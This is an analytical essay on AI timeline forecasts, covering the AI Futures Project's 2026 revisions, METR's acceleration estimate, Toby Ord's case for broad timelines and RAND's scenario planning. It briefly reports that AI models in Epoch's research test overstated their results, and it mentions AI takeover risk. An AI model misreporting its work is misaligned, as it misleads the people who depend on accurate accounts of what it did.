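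By April they had moved their dates earlier, partly because of new measurements and partly because of a new judgment about what those measurements mean. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* cites METR's new tasks and strong results from new models, among other reasons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. If the time horizon doubles steadily every four months, the lower requirement alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

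### A model that doesn't depend on time horizons

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecast dates only a little but added two ways to calculate them. The forecasters had become dissatisfied with time horizons, partly because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. One new method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI.

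An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume that the rest grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. This gives

5 × log2((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months

or May 2028. The result is sensitive to today's uplift, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. An uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value on METR's evidence, would lengthen it to 44 months.

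The full AI Futures Model adds a feedback loop in which AI takes over a growing share of coding, which speeds up research, which improves the AI. Each author gives a range for every uncertain input, such as today's uplift. A program picks one value from each range at random, simulates the years ahead, and records when AI passes each milestone. It repeats this many times with new values. The cumulative probability for a date is the share of runs in which the milestone has arrived by then.

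A run with every input set to its median can give a different date from the median of all runs. Suppose a milestone requires two independent advances, each with a 50% chance of arriving by 2029. If both arrive at their median dates, the milestone arrives in 2029, but the chance that both have happened by then is 25%. The project's website used to show a run with Lifland's median inputs by default, and several newspapers reported that run's dates as Kokotajlo's view.

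The authors then adjust the results by hand to allow for what the model leaves out. In August, for example, Brendan Halstead thought that a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. These are the adjusted forecasts for an automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
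| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The late dates are 40 years apart, but the early ones are within five months of one another. A government that wanted to be ready for a 10% risk could therefore ignore the disagreement about the median.

Kokotajlo was encouraged that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for an automated coder. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the authors chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing some of the inputs.

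### The November 2026 update

On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) substantially changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, which is close to the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. In their August forecasts, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's. By this measure, actual progress is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

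To speed up overall progress 1.7-fold, AI would have to make researchers much more than 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. If research labour has a weight of one-third, as Ho and Whitfill suggest, researchers would have to become about five times as productive.

The new forecasts concern a "superhuman AI researcher", a level AI reaches when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a chance of between 35% and 65% that a top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

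A 35% chance of AGI before 2028 leaves a 65% chance that 2027 will end without it. But the post's full title includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The authors had complained ten months earlier that newspapers had turned a spread of dates into a single year, and they did something similar in their own headline.

They used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive:

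| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much extra speed-up each point on a capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
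| Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |

A toy model by Tom Davidson also suggests 2027, but only if better software alone can sustain an explosion. The methods based on research taste, automation levels and reported speed-up leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work, so their dates may be too late. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which could make the date based on reported speed-up too early.

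The dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 are central estimates, so the uncertainty is wider than that range. Most of the methods also depend on METR's estimate, which comes from Anthropic's data, or on reports by Anthropic and its staff. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff are too optimistic, several of the dates will be wrong together.

The February date deserves particular caution because the authors got it by discarding every run that didn't match METR's estimate, including more than 96% of the runs in Kokotajlo's version. The remaining runs have unusual combinations of inputs, and all come from a model that had just failed to predict the speed-up. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, they ruled out some of the steepest growth, and the dates became later.

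Discarding runs in this way also treats METR's estimate as if it were exact. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to a true speed-up of 1.2, 26% to 1.4 and 4% to 1.7. METR then reports 1.7, using a method that is five times as likely to give that result when the true figure is 1.7 as when it is 1.2, and twice as likely as when it is 1.4. The forecaster should now give 45% to 1.2, 42% to 1.4 and 13% to 1.7. To move nearly all the way to 1.7, the forecaster must either think METR's evidence is much stronger than this or decide that the original forecast was badly made. Lifland and colleagues mostly decided that their original forecast was badly made. They looked for mistakes in their model but reached no strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

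### How strong the evidence of acceleration is

METR had evidence beyond a benchmark. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

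The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If 1.4 is right and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.3. That is at the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz, so there would be little reason to change a forecast like Greenblatt's.

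The acceleration is also harder to see from outside. Unreleased models make it hard to maintain that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

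Google DeepMind reported a different experience in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment. In late November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

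Both companies may be describing their own progress accurately. If Anthropic uses AI more effectively in research, or started doing so earlier, its progress would accelerate while Google's stayed steady. An estimate covering all developers would then fall between the two. Kavukcuoglu's remarks suggest that Google's position may have changed since its report, but an interview is weaker evidence than a company's measurements.

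Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested research ability directly by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

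This result doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people supply the ideas. It is a stronger objection to the forecast for 2027, because a superhuman AI researcher would have to supply the ideas too. AI would have to go from achieving 15% of a human result to outperforming the best people, which is a large improvement. Projecting straight-line growth in research taste means assuming that AI will make this improvement on schedule.

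Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that progress is accelerating but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Others have moved to shorter timelines, including Paul Christiano, who now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

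### If 2028 begins without a superhuman AI researcher

If the event hasn't happened by 1 January 2028, a forecaster has to remove the probability given to earlier dates and scale up the rest to total 100%. A forecaster who had given 50% to dates before 2028 and 20% to 2028 should then give 40% to 2028.

That calculation is enough for a forecaster with a single theory of how AI progresses, but one with several theories also learns which of them to trust. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two theories. On the fast theory, the event has an 80% chance of happening each year from 2027, if it hasn't happened already. On the slow theory, the chance is 10% a year.

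| Event happens in | Forecast at the start of 2027 | Forecast at the start of 2028, if it hasn't happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 45% | – |
| 2028 | 12.5% | 23% |
| 2029 | 6% | 10% |
| 2030 | 4% | 7% |
| Later | 33% | 60% |
| Median | 2028 | 2032 |

A year without the event had a 20% chance under the fast theory and a 90% chance under the slow one, so the weight on the fast theory falls from 50% to 18%. After one year, the median is four years later than before. The forecaster has followed the rules of probability exactly, though a newspaper might report the change as an embarrassing retreat.

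A real forecaster would have more evidence than whether the event had happened. If AI were speeding up research fivefold by December 2027, the fast theory would still look good despite the missed date. If the speed-up were still 1.7-fold, the slow theory would look even better than in the table. And if companies had deliberately slowed down, the missed date would be weak evidence about either theory.

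A year of data doesn't always make a forecast more precise. One AI Futures Model author told a commenter that uncertainty should shrink on average but could easily grow if timelines turn out longer than expected, because the remaining probability spreads over more years. In the example above, the forecaster began with a 45% chance of the event within a year and ended with 60% on dates after 2030.

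### Updating or overreacting

Revisions that keep going the same way are suspicious, though large revisions alone don't show that a forecaster is unreliable. Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060 in 2021, and then moved earlier five times in a row, to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. Lifland had started by assuming that people who work on AI safety are biased towards short timelines. He seems to have made the same mistake as the Metaculus forecasters, who gave too little probability to rapid progress.

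Kokotajlo's median also fell at first, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020. It had fallen further to 2027 by late 2022, stayed there until January 2025, rose to December 2030 a year later and has fallen since. Nobody could have predicted the direction of the next revision from that record, so it passes this test.

Kokotajlo's revisions may still be too large. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event probability p, the squares of all later changes, up to the final 0% or 100%, should add up to p(1 − p) on average. Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI before 2028 goes from 45% to 15% and then to 50%, which is roughly the pattern of Kokotajlo's revisions. The two squared changes add up to 0.21, and the final move from 50% to 0% or 100% will add 0.25. The total will be 0.46, compared with an expected 0.25. One forecaster can exceed the average by chance, so this is only weak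 evidence of overreaction, but a few more swings of the same size would be hard to explain as good updating.

Mowshowitz makes a different complaint, that the forecasters should have changed their minds sooner. AI companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 in its document on Claude Opus 5.5. If that estimate was right, the model's 4% was already out of date by October, and part of the November revision was predictable.

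The authors deserve credit for making these criticisms possible. They published their medians, graded their own scenario and admitted that an event they had given less than a 4% chance had apparently happened. Few people who made confident predictions about AI in 2025 have left a record that others can check this closely.

It may not be possible to check the forecast again, however. Since August, the project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues now want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. If the industry does pause, 2027 will pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast would have been right without the pause.

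## Toby Ord's argument for planning with broad timelines

Between April 2025 and November 2026, Kokotajlo's forecasts for AGI moved later by more than two years and then earlier again. Anyone who revised a plan to fit each new median would have done so every few months. Toby Ord argued against planning this way in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay in Forethought's newsletter. Ord thinks nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, so planners should adopt a distribution wide enough to include both short and long timelines.

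Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Some readers objected that these two things could happen years apart. Ord replied that if the milestone were one anyone could check, such as AI replacing 99% of fully remote jobs, forecasters would focus on how hard the last 1% of those jobs are to automate, when a planner wants to know how much time is left to make AI safe.

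### The argument from disagreement

Ord starts with how widely informed forecasts differ. In early 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI comparable to a country of geniuses possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone confident in a narrow range has to believe that well-informed people whose forecasts fall outside it are very unlikely to be right. But Ord points out that when two forecasters are equally good, each has the clearer view only half the time. Forecasters also come from different fields, and no one person is in a good position to judge all their evidence.

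Ord's other reason is that many of these people have broad distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three distributions were right-skewed and overlapped a lot. Ord thinks averaging them would be a reasonable choice for a planner. In a set of forecasts that Epoch AI summarised the same year, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

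We can work out how much each reason contributes. If a planner averages several distributions with equal weight, then

variance of the combined forecast = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose three experts have mean dates of 2030, 2035 and 2045, each with a standard deviation of 8 years. The combined variance is 64 (each expert's own variance) plus 39 (the variance between their means), or 103, which gives a standard deviation of about 10 years. Disagreement adds only about two years to each expert's own uncertainty. If each expert's standard deviation were 2 years instead, the combined standard deviation would be about 6.5 years. Disagreement alone therefore rules out a very narrow range, but experts' doubts about their own forecasts can account for most of the width.

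Averaging doesn't help if the experts are all wrong in the same direction. Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant something like ten to twenty years. That is now what many people with long timelines expect. A planner who averaged expert opinion in 2020 would have had a broad distribution, but it would have been centred decades later than a similar average today.

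### What a single year leaves out

Kokotajlo is a leading figure among people with short timelines, and Ord uses Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for AGI to show how broad even a short timeline can be. The distribution peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance that AGI arrives by then. Its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a similar shape but is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

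One harm of reducing such a forecast to a single year is that people treat the year as a deadline. Ord thinks most people understand it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened, though academics may hope they will read it as a median. Told "four years", almost everyone would expect something between three and five years. When the year passes without incident, the forecaster and everyone who seemed to agree look discredited.

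Ord expected this to happen to the AI 2027 scenario in 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, the title came from Kokotajlo's median forecast when the authors began their first draft in January 2024. Their November 2026 forecasts point to 2027 again, so if the year passes without the predicted events, critics will be able to say that the same group named 2027 twice.

Relying on one date also harms planning, because people miss the chance to prepare for AI arriving earlier and to use the extra time if it arrives later.

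### A precaution that will probably be wasted

Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term. The first row of the table gives the probability that AI arrives in each term. The other rows give the net value of three hypothetical precautions, depending on when AI arrives.

| | Current term, to January 2029 | Next term, 2029–2033 | Following term, 2033–2037 | Later | Expected value |
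|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 28% | 35% | 13% | 24% | |
| Emergency plan | +9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1.80 |
| Four-year programme | −2 | +6 | +6 | +6 | 3.76 |
| Training new specialists | −1 | −1 | +4 | +4 | 0.85 |

The emergency plan costs 1. It prevents a loss of 10 only if AI arrives during the current term, because the government will have something better by later terms. Its expected value is 0.28 × 10 − 1, or 1.8. The four-year programme costs 2 and prevents a loss of 8 from January 2029 onwards. Training specialists costs 1 and prevents a further loss of 5 from January 2033 onwards.

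A government that planned only for the most likely term would see the emergency plan and the training as a waste of money and fund only the programme, for an expected value of 3.76. Funding all three has an expected value of 6.41. The emergency plan has a 72% chance of being useless, but it is still worth buying, like fire insurance for a house that will probably never burn.

A precaution is worth its cost whenever the chance of needing it exceeds that cost divided by the loss it prevents. That threshold is 10% for the emergency plan, 25% for the programme and 20% for the training. The government therefore doesn't need an exact forecast. The emergency plan is worth its cost whether the chance of arrival in the current term is 12% or 60%, a range that covers most of the disagreement among forecasters.

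The sizes of the losses matter just as much. Nobody knows them well either, and a broad distribution over dates doesn't help estimate them. If the emergency plan prevented a loss of only 3, its expected benefit would be 0.84, less than it costs.

### Hedging towards an early arrival

Ord recommends hedging, by which he means working on early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world will be least prepared. The size of the hedge depends on what people in this debate call leverage, which is how much good a given effort does in one scenario compared with another. Suppose AI arrives early with probability p, and the same effort does L times as much good in that case as it would if AI came late. If every doubling of the effort devoted to a scenario adds the same benefit, the best share to devote to an early arrival is

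share = pL/(pL + 1 − p)

With p at 28% and no difference in leverage, the share is also 28%. The share rises to 44% if effort does twice as much good in the early case, and to 66% if it does five times as much. Devoting 90% of all effort to an early arrival would make sense only if L were about 23.

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little to hedge against AI arriving early. People who already work on AI safety may be making the opposite mistake by betting on an early arrival, but he isn't sure because it is hard to see all the work that people are doing. One reader replied that even this community hedges badly. The reader argued that too few people are trying to slow AI down, which would help most if AI is coming soon, and that research on problems other than alignment rarely explains how anyone could solve them in a few years.

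Later arrival dates require different plans as well as more patient ones. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as today. By 2035, a bubble might have burst and removed today's leading companies, and China might make its own advanced chips after 13 years of American export controls. Ord advises people to be less attached to plans that depend on today's circumstances and more open to ideas that would be impossible now. He also suggests spending less time on daily news about which company is ahead.

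### Books, research fields and other slow projects

People who expect AI soon often dismiss projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field, completing a PhD or writing a book. Ord used to think there was no time for another book after *The Precipice*, which is about risks to humanity's survival. He now considers that a mistake. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan, sell and write it and wait for readers. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

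This depends heavily on whose forecast we use. The last column of the table shows how much better a five-year project must be than an immediate one, assuming the five-year project is worth nothing once AI has arrived. The three forecasts concern slightly different levels of AI, so the comparison is rough.

| Forecast | Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value the project keeps | Advantage it needs |
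|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | 20% | 80% | 1.25 times |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | about 50% | about 50% | 2 times |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | at least 35% to 65% | at most 35% to 65% | at least 1.5 to 2.9 times |

The last row uses only the chance of arrival before 2028, so the advantage actually needed is larger. Some slow projects could still pass the test, because a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

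Ord's examples of slow projects are impressive, but they are projects that succeeded. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance, and hundreds of people now work in it. A fair estimate of what slow projects achieve would also have to count books that nobody read and organisations that closed. Ord adds that work on AI safety is probably worth more now, while few people do it, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late.

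A project that isn't finished before advanced AI arrives may still have some value. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that an unfinished research programme could guide AI systems that later do alignment research, so people wouldn't have to rely entirely on the AI's own judgment about what to study. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI arrives within five years, too early for a project to be finished, and that the project would then keep a third of its value. Its expected value is 67% of its full value, so it needs to be only 1.5 times as good as an immediate project to match it. This argument applies more to theoretical research than to a book meant to change public opinion.

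### Convenient dates and waiting for certainty

Ord also worries that a minister who learns that experts consider both 2028 and 2045 credible will use the uncertainty as an excuse to choose the more convenient date. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't justify making no preparations by pointing out that experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet.

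Ord objects to waiting for better evidence because the uncertainty is unlikely to go away until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude responses will be possible. Waiting can be a mistake even if the evidence arrives sooner and is perfect. Suppose the government will learn for certain in a year whether AI is coming in the current term, but an emergency plan begun then would prevent a loss of only 3 instead of 10. Acting now is worth 1.8, as before. Waiting saves the cost of the plan in the 72% of cases where nobody needs it, but is worth only 0.28 × (3 − 1), or 0.56. The government should wait only if a plan begun a year later would still prevent a loss of more than about 7.4.

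Scientific agreement can take far longer than a year. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) points out that Svante Arrhenius first estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. Something like a consensus emerged about eighty years later, and the UN's climate panel published its first report 94 years after his estimate. Cotra explains that science is slow because scientists accept only certain kinds of evidence, much as courts do, and she values this because it lets people with different starting assumptions agree. She therefore has some sympathy for critics who say that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, though she disagrees with them about the risk. Those critics could still accept Ord's case against waiting, since people can prepare for several scenarios without giving any of them a probability.

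### The case for concentrating on short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt agreed in a comment on the essay that planners should consider a wide range of dates, but he thinks most people should focus on short timelines. He gave AI a 25% chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also thinks an early arrival would be more dangerous, and that it is easier to prepare for because less will have changed by then. He added that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, but that the reverse is less true.

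The last of these claims does much of the work. Suppose preparations for an early arrival keep a share t of their value if AI comes late, and preparations for a late arrival keep a share u of theirs if AI comes early. With p and L as before, one more person should work on the early case when

pL(1 − u) > (1 − p)(1 − t)

The table shows how large L must be for this to hold, where "early" means within five years.

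| Chance of an early arrival | Each kind of work keeps 20% of its value in the other case | Early work keeps 70%, late work keeps 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 4 | 1.5 |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 1 | 0.4 |

Greenblatt and Ord both accept a broad distribution, but their probabilities lead to different advice. With Greenblatt's probability and the 70% figure, a person should choose the early case even if work there does only half as much good. With Ord's probability and the same 70% figure, work on the early case must do at least one and a half times as much good, or four times as much if little of it carries over.

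Some kinds of early work carry over better than others. A new researcher who learns to test today's models can go on to test later ones, but an agreement with a company is worth much less if the company goes bankrupt in 2030. Some work aimed at short timelines could also do harm. One reader of Greenblatt's comment complained that AI companies use the same reasoning to justify racing ahead, saying that AI is coming soon anyway and that careful people should be the ones to build it.

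Two months before Ord's essay, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) had examined leverage directly. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research, at the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and separates two ways of doing good:

- Reducing the risk that AI takes over. The benefit is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future will be if AI doesn't take over.
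- Making the future better in other ways, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The benefit is the improvement multiplied by the chance that AI doesn't take over.

For the first kind of work, Forethought estimates that a future without AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable with arrival in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because an early and sudden intelligence explosion is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands. Reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly achieve this larger reduction, because they can start at once and few others will be ready. Donors probably could not, since it takes years to hire and train enough people to spend large sums well.

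A movement can also grow over time. The effective altruism community, which funds much work on AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. But governments and other funders would also have more time to act, so each extra dollar might achieve less.

For the second kind of work, Forethought favours timelines of ten years or more, because humanity is more likely to avoid an AI takeover if it has longer to prepare. In his comment, Greenblatt says he finds this the most sympathetic counterargument, although he doubts that so much of the work should be of this kind. Forethought describes its note as rough, and the figures depend on contestable judgments. For example, Forethought rates a future with arrival in 2045 well below one with arrival in 2035, mainly because it expects China and other authoritarian states to have more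 influence by then. But the note shows that leverage varies with a person's job, so "most people" may be too broad a group to advise.

### Forecasters' records and the evidence since March

Ord's argument from disagreement treats informed people as equals. If some of them have much better forecasting records, a planner should give them more weight, and the combined distribution may become narrower. Suppose forecaster A gives a 95% chance that AI arrives before 2050, and forecaster B gives 50%. With equal weights the combined chance is 72.5%, so the 80% interval extends well past 2050. The interval ends by 2050 only if the combined chance reaches 90%, which requires giving A at least eight times as much weight as B.

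A could earn that weight fairly quickly by giving the actual outcome 1.5 times as much probability as B did on each of five or six independent questions. AI forecasters don't yet have such a record. Many of the settled questions concern the same few benchmarks, and in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people with short and long timelines were about equally accurate. Todd found that nearly everyone except company leaders had expected slower progress than occurred. That is a reason to move the whole distribution earlier, but it gives little evidence about how wide the distribution should be.

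The evidence has also changed since March 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt came to expect that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years to decades, if the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) calls METR's November assessment of Anthropic strong evidence for shorter timelines and moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. He therefore thinks full automation of AI research may both come sooner and lead to superintelligence more quickly.

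These changes affect Ord's numbers more than his method. If the chance of arrival in the current presidential term is 50% instead of 28%, the expected value of the emergency plan rises from 1.8 to 4. With a leverage of 2, the best share of effort to devote to an early arrival rises from 44% to 67%. Training specialists is still worthwhile as long as the chance that AI arrives after January 2033 is above 20%. But a planner who follows Ord's advice to be broad still has to decide where to centre the distribution, and the right budget for a median of 2028 is very different from the right budget for a median of 2038.

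The new evidence has not removed the uncertainty. METR reports that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. Mowshowitz would find it surprising but not shocking if no superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. This is close to Ord's advice, although Mowshowitz expects AI much sooner than Ord does.

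### Explaining a distribution to the public

Planners can work with a table of probabilities, but most people will hear about AI timelines in a sentence or two. One reader of the essay said that explaining a distribution to friends would take an hour. When he told people that AI might well transform the world between 2030 and 2040, they found it too vague to be useful.

Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out an arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This wording is honest and easy to remember, but "can't rule out" could mean 2% or 40%. In Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, the chance of arrival before 2030 was roughly 40%, but a minister who heard only that experts couldn't rule it out might reasonably do nothing.

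Another reader proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, since American universities already publish the middle range of their applicants' test scores and families seem to understand it. The first reader thought three numbers would confuse most of his friends more than two would. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's correction of newspaper reports recommended choosing words such as "likely" from a fixed scale, as intelligence analysts do, but this helps only if the audience knows the scale.

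Vague language also makes people seem to disagree more than they do. Two people who both see a 28% chance that AI will transform the world within a few years can sound opposed if one warns that it could happen that soon and the other says it will probably take longer. Ord thinks that in a substantial part of the public argument about timelines, each side is describing a different part of the same distribution.

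Dividing the forecast by presidential term may make it easiest to say aloud. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 numbers, there was about a three in ten chance that AI would match top experts under the current president, three or four in ten that it would do so under the next, and nearly four in ten that it would take longer. People can understand this without knowing what a median is, though a headline writer could still report only one of the three chances.

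## RAND's argument for scenarios and triggers

Ord asks planners to use broader probability distributions, while Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND want planners to depend less on exact probabilities. Their March 2026 report on AGI contains no forecast of its own. They advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider their plans.

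Language models wrote most of the report. The researchers gave outlines to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5, then checked and revised the drafts over many rounds. They say the drafts sometimes cited papers that didn't exist or "conflated distinct concepts", and at least one such conflation remains. One chapter attributes to Grace's survey the definition of human-level AI that Müller and Bostrom used, which is easier to meet. The mistake is awkward because Sarma and colleagues blame differing definitions for much of the disagreement about timelines.

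### Why RAND distrusts exact forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI timelines, in which the experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Most of the influential forecasting models come from one person or a small team, and no outside group has systematically tried to reproduce them. The RAND researchers therefore put little trust in any specific year and much more in the general shift towards earlier dates.

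They also cite an "independent European policy assessment" that puts AGI between 2030 and 2040, possibly earlier. But RAND and the Centre for Future Generations (2025) published that assessment together after reviewing much the same evidence, so it adds little independent support.

Forecasters may also be predicting different stages. An AI system might first exist inside a company, then become part of widely used products, and only later have a measurable effect on society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In war games held in 2024, participants' policy advice varied greatly with their definition of AGI and how much time they thought they had.

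A more practical objection is that a probability doesn't show what a decision would change. If there is a 20% chance that someone will steal a dangerous AI model, the government's case for paying for better security depends on whether it would cut that chance to 5% or only to 19%. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions like this, which requires a separate probability for each option. A plain forecast is enough when a policy isn't meant to change the event. A city can't make an earthquake less likely, but it needs to know the chance of one to decide how strong its bridges should be. Similarly, a plain forecast is enough for an emergency plan in case AI arrives early.

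### Choosing scenarios and sorting policies

Sarma and colleagues start with plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and for which the government is unprepared. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan in the same way, without first agreeing on how likely it is. The RAND researchers describe three views about AI. Some experts think more computing power will be enough to produce AGI by the early 2030s. Others think AGI needs new ideas, which might take until the 2040s or later. A third group accepts that AI may improve quickly but expects the economy to change slowly.

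The RAND researchers mention a long stagnation in AI but don't develop it as a scenario. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* includes one among its five scenarios, which range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion.

The next step is to sort policies by how much they depend on timing. Some are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring government experts who can test AI systems. Others make sense only on certain timelines, such as strict safety rules in the next few years. Sarma and colleagues also match each area of policy to the kind of evidence that should set its timing:

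| Area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When AI shows a dangerous ability, even before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is a danger as soon as it exists |
| Research, training and infrastructure | Continuously | These take years, and stopping and restarting is expensive |
| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Officials can measure these effects and adjust |

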